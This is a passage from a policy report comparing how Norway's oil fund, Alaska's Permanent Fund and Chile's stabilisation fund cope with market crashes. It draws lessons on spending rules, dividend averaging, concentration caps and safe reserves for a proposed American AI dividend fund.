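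Even when bonds gain, Norway owns too few to offset much of its loss on shares. In the 2025 AI correction scenario, its bonds gain 582 billion kroner and its shares lose 7,888 billion, so the bonds offset about 7 percent of the loss. A fund split evenly between shares and bonds would lose only 21.5 percent, but it would earn less in most years. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, moving a fifth of the fund from shares to bonds would leave it about a fifth smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise be.

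### Spending after the fall

If the fund lost 35 percent of its value at the end of September 2026, it would shrink to about 14,300 billion kroner. Three percent of that is 429 billion, and the planned 608 billion for 2027 would exceed that by about 180 billion, or roughly 32,000 kroner per resident.

The government wouldn't have to make the whole cut at once. Suppose it kept spending 608 billion a year for three years and then returned to 3 percent. With no returns and no new oil money, the fund would end up 4.4 percent smaller than if the government had cut spending immediately, and future budgets would get 4.4 percent less from it. That is a fairly small loss for three years of stable hospitals and schools, because 608 billion would still be only 4.3 percent of the reduced fund. A fixed payment from the Sanders fund would take 10.6 percent a year after a 53 percent fall, so a slow adjustment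 would shrink that fund far more.

A longer slump would be much harder. The fund's chief executive, Tangen (August 2026), asked in *The Finance Speech* what would happen if shares lost 80 percent, as in the Great Depression. The fund would drop below 10,000 billion kroner, and 3 percent of it would be about 290 billion, half of what Norway now spends from the fund. Tangen compared the shortfall to the entire defence budget plus the cost of running every hospital in the country. Markets could take a decade to recover.

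If the government kept spending 579 billion a year through that decade, it would use up about 60 percent of what remained, assuming no returns and no new oil money. It would probably need more, given Tangen's warning about lower tax revenue and higher benefit costs. A 10 percent drop in tax revenue from the non-oil economy would add about 156 billion kroner a year to withdrawals, bringing them to roughly 7.6 percent of the fund before any extra benefits. The automatic part of the rule, which is useful in an ordinary recession, would speed up the fund's decline in a depression.

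Tangen thinks a full depression is less likely today because central banks have tools they lacked in 1929. The calculation also assumes that the fund's bonds keep their value. But the AI correction alone would put Norway in a similar but milder position, and its politicians would have to decide whether the slump was temporary before anyone could know.

### The dispute over caps

Technology companies make up 32.2 percent of the fund's shares, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. One way to reduce this concentration would be to cap how much the fund can own of a single company or industry, but Norges Bank (2026) advised the finance ministry against a cap in August.

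The fund roughly follows a world share index, in which each company's weight depends on its market value. The bank argues that these weights reflect what all investors together expect, and that capping them would make the fund miss part of the gains of the most successful companies. Someone would also have to set the cap, and the fund would have to keep selling shares in companies that rose above it, which costs money.

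The bank also doubts that caps would limit the right risk. Investors now value many companies outside the technology sector partly on what AI might do for them, and a cap on the sector would not cover them. A cap on single companies applies to legal entities. If a company with 4 percent of the index split into two companies with 2 percent each, a 3 percent cap would no longer bind, but the fund would own the same businesses.

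Norges Bank's figures suggest that capping each company's share of the index costs little. Its paper *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* tests caps on data from 1994 to mid-2026. World shares returned 8.80 percent a year without a cap and 8.71 percent with a 1 percent cap, a difference that adds up to about 2.5 percent less money after 30 years. A 3 percent cap did slightly better than none. But the caps barely changed how much returns varied, so the test offers little evidence that they reduce risk. The data also end during the AI boom, when the largest companies had just done extremely well, and a crash in their shares would make caps look better.

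The bank also compared how American shares performed after periods when the market was unusually concentrated in large companies and after periods of low concentration. Over the last 50 years, shares beat a safe asset by an average of 7.4 percent a year in the decade after high concentration and 7.6 percent in the decade after low concentration. But in the worst decade after high concentration, shares fell behind the safe asset by 5.5 percent a year, while in the worst decade after low concentration they still beat it by 2.6 percent. The ten-year periods overlap, so the evidence comes from only a few separate episodes. Even so, the managers of a fund that people depend on should consider the worst decade as well as the average one.

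The fund's Expert Council, which advises the government, warned in January 2026 that the way Norway runs the fund may pay too little attention to concentration in particular sectors. The Council wants risk management to prioritize concentration, though it adds that the largest technology companies sell many products in many markets. Tangen told the news agency NTB that companies used to run into different problems, but now a single problem could hit many of them at once (Digi.no, *Tangen*).

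Outside analysts disagree about how much to worry. Javier Capape, a specialist in sovereign wealth funds, calls Norway "unusually exposed" in DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). The finance professor Karin Thorburn says in the same article that the managers have almost no room to depart from the index or protect against a fall. She thinks this is wise, because a manager who bets against the market is as likely to be wrong as right. Tangen told IPE (2026) that any large change would have to come through the fund's mandate, which the government sets.

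The stress tests support the bank's position on this point, although for a reason the bank doesn't give. *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation* puts the fund's stake in the seven best-known American technology giants at $261 billion, so the fund would lose about 12 percent of its total value if all seven became worthless. In the AI correction scenario, it loses 35 percent because nearly all shares fall. Capping its holdings in a few companies can't prevent that, and owning fewer shares overall would help much more.

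The Expert Council wants the government to regularly consider whether the fund should own more kinds of assets, and the central bank agrees. Unlisted property and infrastructure might do better than shares in an AI bust, but they are hard to sell quickly. According to DW, some private equity funds have recently limited withdrawals because they were short of cash.

### Buying shares after they fall

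Norway does have one rule that works against a boom. When shares rise so much that they make up more of the fund than intended, the fund sells some and buys bonds. When shares fall, it does the opposite.

Suppose a fund has $70 in shares and $30 in bonds when the AI correction happens. The shares fall to $32.90 and the bonds rise to $33. To get back to 70 percent in shares, the fund sells $13.20 of bonds and buys shares with the money. If shares then recover completely and bonds stay where they are, the fund will have about $118, compared with $103 if it hadn't bought the extra shares. If shares instead lose another 30 percent, it will have $52, compared with $56.

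A written rule helps because buying is hardest when other investors are selling. During the 2008 crash, Norway was also raising its target for shares from 40 to 60 percent, so the fund bought heavily while prices were low. Its 25.6 percent return in 2009 made up for most of its 2008 loss.

Only an owner that won't need the money soon can follow this rule. After a crash, the fund sells bonds, its safest assets, when the government may also want cash for the unemployed. If the fund sells bonds both to rebalance and to supply that cash for long enough, it will run out of them. The Sanders fund couldn't follow the rule because it would have no bonds to sell.

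### Wealth that a country cannot sell

Besides its fund, Norway owns oil and gas that it hasn't extracted yet. In the 2016 paper *The Elephant in the Ground*, the economists Ton van den Bremer, Frederick van der Ploeg and Samuel Wills argue that oil exporters usually ignore such reserves when they decide how to invest. They recommend considering both kinds of wealth together when choosing investments.

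Their reasoning is the same as in the portfolio rule for wage earners, with oil in the place of future wages. In a simplified version, the amount to hold in shares is

*S* = *w*(*F* + *V*) − *βV*

*F* is the value of the fund, *V* is the value of the oil in the ground, and *w* is the fraction of total wealth the country wants in shares. *β* again measures how strongly the unsellable wealth moves with shares.

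Suppose a country has an $80 billion fund and $40 billion of oil, and wants half of this combined wealth in shares. If the oil were perfectly safe, the country would hold $60 billion of shares, or 75 percent of the fund. But if the oil tends to lose 3 percent when shares lose 10 percent, it carries as much share-price risk as $12 billion of shares. The country should therefore hold only $48 billion of shares, or 60 percent of the fund. Once it has sold all the oil and the fund has grown to $120 billion, it should hold $60 billion of shares, or 50 percent. Norway's fixed target of 70 percent does not adjust for the amount of oil left or its risk.

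By the same logic, an oil exporter should own fewer oil companies than other investors do, and more of the companies that benefit from cheap oil. Norges Bank proposed in 2017 to drop oil and gas shares from the fund's index. The government agreed in 2019 to sell only its shares in companies that specialise in exploration and production, and kept those in the large integrated companies.

The economists also recommend basing spending on total wealth, including the oil, rather than on the fund alone. A country could then spend some of the oil money before pumping the oil, but it should save extra to guard against any oil-price risk it cannot hedge.

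The practical difficulty is that *β* changes. Oil prices fell along with shares in late 2008 and in 2020, but in 2022 Norway's gas income rose sharply while shares fell. A fund that had adjusted its holdings based on the first two episodes would have misjudged the third.

Schrager argues that the US government already has a stake in AI through its taxes. That stake is the closest US equivalent to Norway's oil in the ground. Suppose the government receives a fund of $1,000 billion, and its future AI taxes are worth $500 billion today and rise and fall one for one with AI shares. If it wants 20 percent of its combined $1,500 billion in AI, it should have $300 billion there. It already has $500 billion through the taxes, so the fund should own no AI shares. Filling the fund with them would be like Norway investing its oil money in oil companies. But the fund should own AI shares if they mostly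 rise when AI is destroying taxable wages.

### The krone's cushion

The fund holds assets in dollars, euros and yen, but Norway's government spends in kroner. When the krone falls, each dollar, euro or yen buys more kroner. The krone tends to fall in a crisis because investors leave small currencies and Norway's economy depends on oil. The weaker krone added 506 billion kroner to the fund's value in 2008 and 642 billion in 2022.

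Tangen also credits a weak krone for part of the fund's long-term success. Over the last 15 years, world shares returned 11 percent a year in dollars but 14 percent in kroner.

This protection is only partial. Norwegians also buy imported phones, cars and food, which become more expensive when the krone falls. The extra kroner the fund gains can help pay nurses' wages, but they don't buy more medical equipment from abroad. The effect can also reverse. In 2026 the krone rose, which cost the fund 427 billion kroner between January and June and another 472 billion in the third quarter, when the currency effect was larger than the investment losses.

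In a global crisis, currency movements would probably add to the losses of an American fund that invested around the world. The dollar often rises at such times, as it did in late 2008 and in 2022, because investors everywhere want it. If foreign assets lose 30 percent and the krone falls by 10 percent against their currencies, a Norwegian owner loses 22 percent in kroner. If the dollar rises by 10 percent instead, an American owner of the same assets loses 36 percent in dollars.

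But the dollar might fall in a crisis that starts in the United States. It weakened for several years after early 2002, as the technology bust was ending, and it fell together with American shares during the tariff shock of April 2025. An AI bust would hit American companies hardest and would probably lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, so foreigners might pull their money out. Foreign shares and bonds would then be worth more in dollars, which would give a globally invested American fund some of Norway's protection. A fund that owned only American AI companies would not have this protection.

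## Alaska: an annual dividend from averaged returns

Norway's oil fund pays into the national budget. Alaska's fund also pays an equal yearly dividend directly to residents, and has done so since 1982. That makes it the closest existing model for the cheques an American AI fund might send. Alaska averages the fund's results over five years to keep withdrawals steady, but the dividend has still fallen sharply, once after a market crash and once because the state was short of oil money.

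### What the constitution protects

In 1976 Alaskans voted to put at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. These royalties are the share of production that oil companies owe the state as the landowner. The legislature raised the fund's share to 50 percent for leases signed after 1979 (Alaska Statutes, *Sec. 37.13.010. Alaska permanent fund*, 2018).

The state can use this money, the principal, only for income-producing investments. The income has much weaker protection. It goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", according to the constitutional text in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, so the constitution does not protect the dividend. Voters knew in 1976 that the income would go to the general fund, because the ballot summary, which Commonwealth North (2026) reproduced, also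 said so.

State law keeps the fund's income in a separate earnings reserve account. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* explains that this account receives only realised income, meaning dividends, interest, rent and the profit or loss on assets the fund has sold. If the fund buys a share for $10 and the price rises to $30, lawmakers can't spend the $20 gain until the fund sells the share. They can spend everything in the earnings account through the ordinary budget.

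### Two ways to average

The original dividend formula, in Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) and the section that follows it, uses realised income from the last five fiscal years:

*B* = ½ × 0.21 × (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄ + *N*₅)

*B* is the total for dividends and each *N* is one year's realised income. If the fund realises $12 billion over five years, 21 percent of that is $2.52 billion, and half, $1.26 billion, goes to dividends. Split among the 616,000 people who received a dividend in 2008, that would be about $2,040 each. Before it is halved, the 21 percent share is capped at the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings account.

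In 2018 the legislature added a second rule, which limits how much the state can withdraw for dividends and public services together:

*A* = 0.05 × (*V*₂ + *V*₃ + *V*₄ + *V*₅ + *V*₆)/5

*A* is the yearly withdrawal, *V*₂ is the fund's market value at the end of the fiscal year two years earlier, *V*₃ is its value a year before that, and so on. For the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the average is $79.9 billion and the withdrawal is $4.0 billion. Because the formula skips the most recent year, lawmakers know the amount a year before they start spending it.

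The table compares how both rules, and a third that pays 5 percent of the latest year-end value, handle a sudden fall. Each rule pays $1,000 per person at first. The fund loses 53 percent in the first year, after that year's payment, and recovers fully during the third. Realised income is also 53 percent lower in the first two years. Under the 2018 rule, dividends get a constant share of the withdrawal.

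| Year | 5% of latest value | Original rule | 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crash) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $470 | $890 | $1,000 |
| 3 (recovery) | $470 | $790 | $890 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $790 | $790 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $790 | $790 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $790 | $790 |
| 7 | $1,000 | $890 | $790 |
| 8 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $890 |
| 9 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each person loses a total of $1,060 under each of the three rules. Averaging spreads that loss over six years instead of two, so the payment never falls by more than 21 percent, but most of the cut comes after prices have recovered. This suits someone who loses a job in the second year and finds another in the fourth, but is worse for someone still out of work in the sixth.

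Averaging also means selling more shares when prices are low. If prices never recovered, the 2018 rule would use up about a sixth of the remaining fund over five years, on top of what the 5 percent rule would take.

### The dividend after the 2008 crash

The original formula went through the 2008 crash. The table combines dividends from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* with returns and unemployment rates from the Alaska Department of Administration's financial report for 2017. Returns are for fiscal years, which end in June, a few months before the dividend goes out. The last column shows what residents would have received if the state had instead paid out half of 5 percent of the fund's value that June.

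| Year | Fund's return | Alaska unemployment | Dividend | Half of 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 6.2% | $1,654 | – |
| 2008 | −3.6% | 6.7% | $2,069 | $1,460 |
| 2009 | −18.0% | 8.0% | $1,305 | $1,200 |
| 2010 | 11.7% | 8.0% | $1,281 | $1,300 |
| 2011 | 20.6% | 7.6% | $1,174 | $1,560 |
| 2012 | 0.0% | 7.0% | $878 | $1,570 |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 6.5% | $900 | $1,770 |

Averaging delayed part of the cut until the recovery. The annual dividend was about $1,290 in the two years when unemployment peaked, and about $890 in 2012 and 2013, when more people had work. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) attributed that year's $900 payment partly to the crash five years earlier. In 2014 the bad year dropped out of the average and the dividend more than doubled to $1,884, as Fox News (2015) reported.

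But nearly two-thirds of the dividend's fall between 2008 and 2012 came in the first year, just as unemployment jumped. The total cash households received from the state fell even more, because in 2008 the state had added a one-time energy payment of $1,200 (Feidt 2008, *Highest PFD ever*).

The formula failed to smooth the first year because realised income swings much more than the fund's value. Total dividends fell by $460 million in 2009. Under the formula, that implies five-year income fell by roughly $4 billion when fiscal 2009 replaced fiscal 2004, so the fund had probably sold assets at large losses. California's capital-gains taxes have the same weakness because they also depend on realised gains.

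The simple-percentage dividend would have fallen only 18 percent in 2009, while the actual dividend fell 37 percent, and it would have passed its 2008 level by 2011. In the worst years, the two would have paid about the same in dollars. The lesson for an AI fund is to average market values rather than realised profits, as Alaska has done for withdrawals since 2018.

Not everyone had recovered by 2012, when the dividend reached its low. FRED's *Total Unemployed, Plus All Marginally Attached Workers, Plus Total Employed Part Time* is a broader measure of unemployment that also counts people who had given up looking for work or could find only part-time jobs. It averaged 11.2 percent in 2007, 14.3 percent in 2010 and 13.0 percent in 2012.

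This was also a fairly easy test. Alaska lost only 2,100 jobs in 2009, or 0.7 percent, according to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Economic Trends* (2010). The wellhead value of its oil then rose from $62 a barrel in fiscal 2009 to $104 in fiscal 2012, so the government had plenty of money and no reason to cut the dividend.

### The 2016 veto

That changed when oil prices collapsed, from $97 a barrel at the wellhead in fiscal 2014 to $33 two years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates Alaska's recession from March 2015 to April 2018 and attributes job losses across the economy partly to the state government's dependence on oil revenue.

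At first the dividend worked as good insurance. In October 2015, seven months into the recession, Alaskans received a record $2,072, because the fund had done well in world markets while oil prices were falling. The formula would have produced a similar amount for 2016, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and each resident received $1,022.

The fund could easily have paid the rest. It had earned a small positive return that year, and the earnings account held $8.6 billion, about 13 times what the veto saved. Walker argued that the state faced deficits of several billion dollars a year and would soon empty its reserves if nothing changed. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. A state senator and two former senators had argued that the law made the transfer to the dividend automatic, but the court ruled that the dividend needs approval in the budget every year,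 like any other programme.

The cut took about $4,000 in dividends from a family of four, rich or poor, while jobs and wages were falling. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska drops most jobs since 1980s recession* reported that Alaska had 5,530 fewer jobs in the first half of 2016 than a year earlier, and that total wages fell 4.5 percent. The unemployment rate barely reflected the job losses, rising only from 6.4 to 6.6 percent, because many older workers retired.

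### Steady withdrawals, unsteady dividends

Since the veto, lawmakers have set the dividend instead of following the formula, starting with $1,100 in 2017. The 2018 rule limits the total they can take from the fund but lets them decide how to divide it between dividends and services. The table compares each year's withdrawal with the dividend from the same budget. The payments for 2022 and 2026 include energy relief.

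| Year | Withdrawal from the fund | Dividend per person | Cost of dividends relative to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.7 billion | $1,600 | 38% |
| 2019 | $2.9 billion | $1,606 | 35% |
| 2020 | $3.1 billion | $992 | 20% |
| 2021 | $3.1 billion | $1,114 | 23% |
| 2022 | $3.4 billion | $3,284 | 60% |
| 2023 | $3.5 billion | $1,312 | 23% |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $1,702 | 29% |
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $1,000 | 18% |
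| 2026 | $4.0 billion | $1,200 | 18% |

The new averaging rule has so far kept withdrawals from falling, even after the fund lost about 7 percent of its value in fiscal 2022. The dividend has been far less stable, and its swings were procyclical. It fell 38 percent in 2020, when the pandemic put many Alaskans out of work, and nearly tripled in 2022, when high oil prices raised state revenue and jobs were plentiful.

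Politics also affects the size of the dividend. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. For 2026 the legislature approved another $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). War had pushed up oil prices and brought in nearly $600 million of extra revenue, but some of that went to schools (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026).

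Lawmakers must weigh the dividend against other spending, because the fund now provides more than half of the money they can spend freely. The 2025 dividend cost about $685 million, and only the education and health departments cost more. A dividend of $3,900 a person would have cost around $2.7 billion, more than those two departments together, and left only $1.1 billion of the withdrawal for everything else.

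Supporters of a larger dividend reply that cutting it is like taxing every resident the same dollar amount. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that this hurts middle- and lower-income families most because they have little other investment income. Nationally, the richest fifth of households averaged about $10,200 from investments and property in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. An income tax would take more from people who could afford it, but unlike a dividend cut, it would require people to file returns. Poorer families also depend more on schools and health care, however, so a larger dividend could hurt them if it led to deep cuts in those services.

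### When the spendable account runs low

The Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026 after a return of 12.42 percent, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). But the state can spend only what is in the earnings account, so it might be unable to make a full withdrawal.

This nearly happened in 2009. The account shrank from about $5 billion to $420 million in a year, while the whole fund was still worth $29.9 billion. If the fund had realised no income in fiscal 2010, the cap in the original formula would have limited the dividend to about $330, instead of the $1,281 people received.

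The account matters more under the 2018 rule because it now also supports schools and other services. If the account held $6 billion, the state withdrew $4 billion a year, and a long slump cut realised income to $2 billion a year, the account would be empty in three years. The fund's managers could normally raise realised income by selling shares at a profit, but a crash leaves fewer profitable shares to sell.

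The state can make the account last longer by skipping inflation-proofing, the yearly transfer that preserves the principal's purchasing power. It made no such transfer in fiscal 2025 or 2026, although the fund realised $8.2 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Skipping the transfer leaves more money to spend, but inflation then reduces the real value of the principal, which the constitution protects.

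The fund's trustees want to solve the problem by merging the two accounts. In a 2024 paper, they recommended a constitutional amendment that would create a single endowment and limit withdrawals to a percentage of its market value. The state could then withdraw its usual amount in a crash even if the fund had no realised profits. The limit would also be harder to break than today's, which is an ordinary law the legislature can change or override.

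The drawback is that the state could sell part of the principal after a crash, which the constitution now forbids. Under a 5 percent limit and a five-year average, a long slump would slowly shrink savings that voters meant to be permanent. An amendment about withdrawals would also not protect the dividend unless it guaranteed residents a share.

### Two ways to lose a dividend

Alaska's payments fell 37 percent in 2009 because of market losses, and 51 percent in 2016 because the government needed the money and the governor vetoed part of the payment. Market losses and political decisions require different protections. Averaging returns over a longer period would have softened the 2009 cut, but no formula for measuring returns could have prevented the veto. Ireland's government similarly used the country's pension reserve to rescue banks.

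Alaska was fortunate that the market crash and the collapse in oil revenue came separately. Oil revenue recovered quickly after the 2008 crash, and the fund was growing when oil revenue collapsed in 2015. If a governor had vetoed half the dividend after the formula cut it from $2,069 to $1,305, each resident would have received about $650.

An American AI fund would be more likely to face both at once, because a crash in AI shares would also cut federal tax revenue. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have to approve each payment, as Alaska's legislature does. Congress could instead authorise the payments permanently by law, as it has for Social Security pensions, so that they would continue unless it passed a new law to stop them. It could still pass such a law in a crisis, and money promised to households would not be available for hospitals or unemployment benefits.

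## Chile: a safe reserve spent in a slump

Alaska cut its dividend when oil revenue collapsed. Chile depends on copper in a similar way, but when the copper price crashed in late 2008, the government sent poorer households extra money. It paid for this from a reserve kept in foreign bonds and bank deposits. Chile has since spent most of what remained, some of it in years without a slump.

### A budget based on long-run prices

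Chile's government owns Codelco, one of the world's largest copper producers, and taxes private mines. Since 2001 it has aimed to base its spending on what it would collect if copper prices and the economy were at their long-run levels. In simplified form, the rule is

*G* = *T* × *Y*₀/*Y* + *C* − *Q*(*P* − *P*₀) + *D*

*G* is the spending the rule allows, *T* is tax revenue from outside mining, and *Y* and *Y*₀ are the economy's actual and long-run output. *C* is the government's copper income, *Q* the amount of copper it sells, and *P* and *P*₀ the actual and long-run copper prices. *D* is the deficit the government allows itself in a normal year.

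Suppose *D* is zero, the long-run copper price is $4 a pound and the state sells 3 billion pounds a year. In a boom, output is 2 percent above its long-run level, taxes bring in $71.4 billion, and copper at $5 brings in $9 billion. The rule allows $76 billion of spending, so the government saves $4.4 billion. In a slump, output is 3 percent below its long-run level, taxes bring in $67.9 billion, and copper at $3 brings in $3 billion. The rule still allows $76 billion, so the government takes the missing $5.1 billion from its savings.

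Politicians would like *Y*₀ and *P*₀ to be high, so Chile leaves these estimates to two panels of outside experts. Each member of the copper panel forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the government drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The other panel estimates long-run output. In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that governments overestimated their budget balance three years ahead by an average of 1.5 percent of GDP, with a larger bias in booms.

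However, the experts' estimate of the long-run copper price has followed the market upwards. It was $1.21 a pound for the 2007 budget and $3.02 for 2012, and Dipres, Chile's budget office, was using $4.09 in early 2025. A panel forecasting AI profits would have a harder job, because copper has more than a century of price history and AI companies have only a few years of profits and losses.

### What the money did in 2009

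The rule produced large surpluses when copper boomed. In 2008 copper averaged about $3.15 a pound, while the government had based its budget on $1.37. It put part of its surpluses into a pension reserve and most of the rest into the Economic and Social Stabilization Fund, which it set up in 2007. By the end of 2008 the stabilisation fund held $20.2 billion, or about 11 percent of GDP.

All of this money was held abroad, mainly in government bonds and bank deposits. The fund's euro government bonds alone reached a record $6.6 billion that December, according to CEIC's *Chile Economic and Social Stabilization Fund*. Chilean shares would probably have fallen with copper, and foreign assets gave Chile the same kind of currency cushion that Norway had. Investing abroad also kept the boom from pushing up the peso and hurting other exporters. The fund gained about $1.2 billion in 2008, while world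 shares lost around 40 percent.

In 2009 the government withdrew $9.3 billion, more than 5 percent of GDP. Much of this replaced lost copper and tax revenue, so ministries could keep spending. The government also launched a $4 billion stimulus with public works, temporary tax cuts, wage subsidies for young workers and new capital for Codelco. Poorer families received 40,000 pesos (about $70) for each eligible dependant in March and again in August. A family with three children received about three-quarters of the monthly minimum wage each time.

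Chile's economy shrank by 1 to 2 percent in 2009 and grew by more than 5 percent in 2010, despite a huge earthquake that February. This doesn't prove that the stimulus worked, because the central bank had also cut its interest rate from 8.25 to 0.5 percent, and copper was back above $3 a pound by the end of 2009. Unemployment still rose above 10 percent. The clearest achievement is that the government could raise spending during a crash without selling shares or rushing to borrow.

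### How the reserve ran down

The table shows the fund's largest movements. The figures from 2019 come from the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Monthly Report of the Economic and Social Stabilization Fund September 2025* (2025) and later official reports. Returns and changes in bond prices account for the remaining differences in value.

| Period | Paid in | Withdrawn | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
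| 2008 | $5.0 billion | – | $20.2 billion |
| 2009 | – | $9.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2019 | – | $2.6 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 2020 | – | $4.1 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 2021 | – | $6.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2022 | $6.0 billion | – | $7.5 billion |
| 2023 | – | $1.6 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2024 | – | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | – | – | $3.9 billion |
| January–June 2026 | – | – | $3.9 billion |

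The fund existed for emergencies like the pandemic, but the largest withdrawal of that period came in 2021, when copper was expensive and the economy grew by more than 11 percent. The government was then sending monthly emergency payments to most households. Many still needed help, but the extra spending also contributed to inflation, which passed 14 percent in 2022. The withdrawals of 2023 and 2024 are harder to defend, since there was no crisis in either year.

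The fund is now worth about 1 percent of GDP. Since 2007 the government has paid in $27.8 billion and taken out $28.3 billion, according to Dipres' *Reporte Activos Consolidados del Tesoro Público* (2026), so the remaining balance comes entirely from investment returns.

The expert panels could not prevent this, because politicians still choose *D*. Chile at first aimed for a structural surplus (adjusted for copper prices and the economy) of 1 percent of GDP. For 2026 it aims for a structural deficit of 2.6 percent, or about $10 billion. Copper and the economy would have to bring in that much more than their long-run amounts before the government had a surplus to save. The fund received no deposit in the first half of 2026, and copper traded at $6.65 a pound in October.

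Chile has also missed its targets. The 2025 target was a structural deficit of 1.1 percent of GDP, which the government loosened to 1.6 percent that September, the country's independent fiscal council told the Senate (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2025). The result was 3.7 percent. It was the third miss in a row, according to The Rio Times' *Chile’s Deficit Hits Post-Pandemic High as Kast Inherits a $13 Billion Gap*.

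The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo blames two decades of weakening finances on spending laws that relied on optimistic revenue forecasts. The main recent example in its *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) is a law against tax evasion. Officials expected it to raise almost 1.5 percent of GDP a year and have since cut that forecast to 0.5 percent. Outside experts estimate only long-run copper prices and output, while the ministry forecasts the tax revenue itself. The experts therefore need to check every important forecast, or the unchecked ones will be too optimistic.

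Chile has recently tightened parts of the system. The government now also aims to keep its debt below 45 percent of GDP, and a 2024 law gave the fiscal council more to monitor. But the ministry has proposed a new way to calculate the structural balance, which lowers the projected 2026 deficit from 3.7 to 2.8 percent of GDP without changing any spending. The new method may be better, but it also brings the government closer to its target.

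Finance minister Jorge Quiroz wants to refill the fund by selling state property and has asked every ministry to list what it owns (Alonso, 2026, *Hacienda refrenda compromiso de cumplir meta fiscal este año*). The Treasury held more than $9.6 billion of other cash in August (Valdenegro, 2026, *La caja fiscal se dispara en agosto*). The government expects to use much of its cash to repay debt by the end of 2027, so this money isn't a second reserve.

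### Do such funds steady spending elsewhere?

Naotaka Sugawara tested this in a 2014 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using data on 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012. Government spending was 13 percent less volatile in countries with stabilisation funds, after allowing for other differences between them. In a typical country, a fund would cut a 10 percent swing in spending to about 8.7 percent, which is helpful but modest.

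Even that may overstate the funds' effect, because careful governments are more likely to set them up. A 2001 IMF study by Jeffrey Davis and colleagues found that spending followed resource income less closely in some countries with funds. But it did not detect a change when the funds began, which suggests that these governments were already cautious. California's reserve and Chile's fund both show that a government can follow a saving rule and still spend the money in a good year.

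An AI fund would need a rule for withdrawals as well as deposits. Chile's 2026 budget bill (Dipres, *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos Año 2026*) would require the finance ministry to tell Congress about each withdrawal and its purpose within three days, which would make misuse visible but wouldn't prevent it. A stricter rule could allow withdrawals only when unemployment has risen by, say, one percentage point within a year.

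### The price of safety

Suppose a public fund holds $20,000 of AI shares per person and each year pays out 5 percent of their value, or $1,000. It also keeps two years of payouts, $2,000 per person, in safe bonds. If the shares fall 53 percent, the yearly payout drops to $470, and the reserve can cover the missing $530 for almost four years. If the reserve had also been in shares, it would be worth only $940 and last less than two years.

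In return, the fund gives up the higher average return on shares. If shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, a reserve of $2,000 per person costs $80 per person a year. For a fund that pays $350 billion a year, as Sanders expects his to, a two-year reserve would be $700 billion and cost $28 billion a year. The cost also compounds. Over ten years, $2,000 grows to about $3,580 in shares at 6 percent a year, but only to about $2,440 in bonds at 2 percent.

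Chile's stabilisation fund has earned low returns in exchange for safety. From April 2007 to March 2026 it returned 1.65 percent a year in dollars, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Reporte Trimestral Fondo de Estabilización Económica y Social T1 2026* (2026). American inflation was higher over the same period. In the second quarter of 2026 the fund gained 0.2 percent, while Chile's pension reserve, which has half its money in shares, gained almost 8 percent.

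Whether the reserve is worth its cost depends on how much more a dollar is worth in a crash. Write *e* for the average extra return on shares (4 percent), *p* for the yearly chance of a crash and *L* for the gap between the returns on bonds and shares in a crash year. Holding bonds gains *pL* on average from crashes and loses *e* + *pL* in all other years. The reserve pays off if a dollar in a crash is worth more than

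*m* = 1 + *e*/(*pL*)

times a dollar in a normal year. With an 8 percent yearly chance of a crash, the rough figure from the record since 2000, and bonds that hold their value, *m* is 1.9. The table gives other cases, using the share and bond returns from Norway's 2025 stress tests for the second and fourth columns.

| Yearly chance of a crash | Bonds gain 10%, shares lose 53% | Bonds unchanged, shares lose 53% | Bonds lose 15%, shares lose 39% |
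|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 8% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 12% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

With the strong dislike of losses in Chen's model, a dollar in the bust is worth 1.5 times as much as usual if everyone consumes 10 percent less, which isn't enough to justify the reserve at an 8 percent chance of a crash. But if a quarter of people consume 40 percent less and the rest lose nothing, a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much on average, and 7.7 times as much to the people who cut back. The reserve is therefore good value if it goes mainly to people who lose their jobs, and may be poor value if everyone gets the same cheque. Equal payments can still justify the reserve when losses are concentrated, but most of the money then goes to people who have lost nothing.

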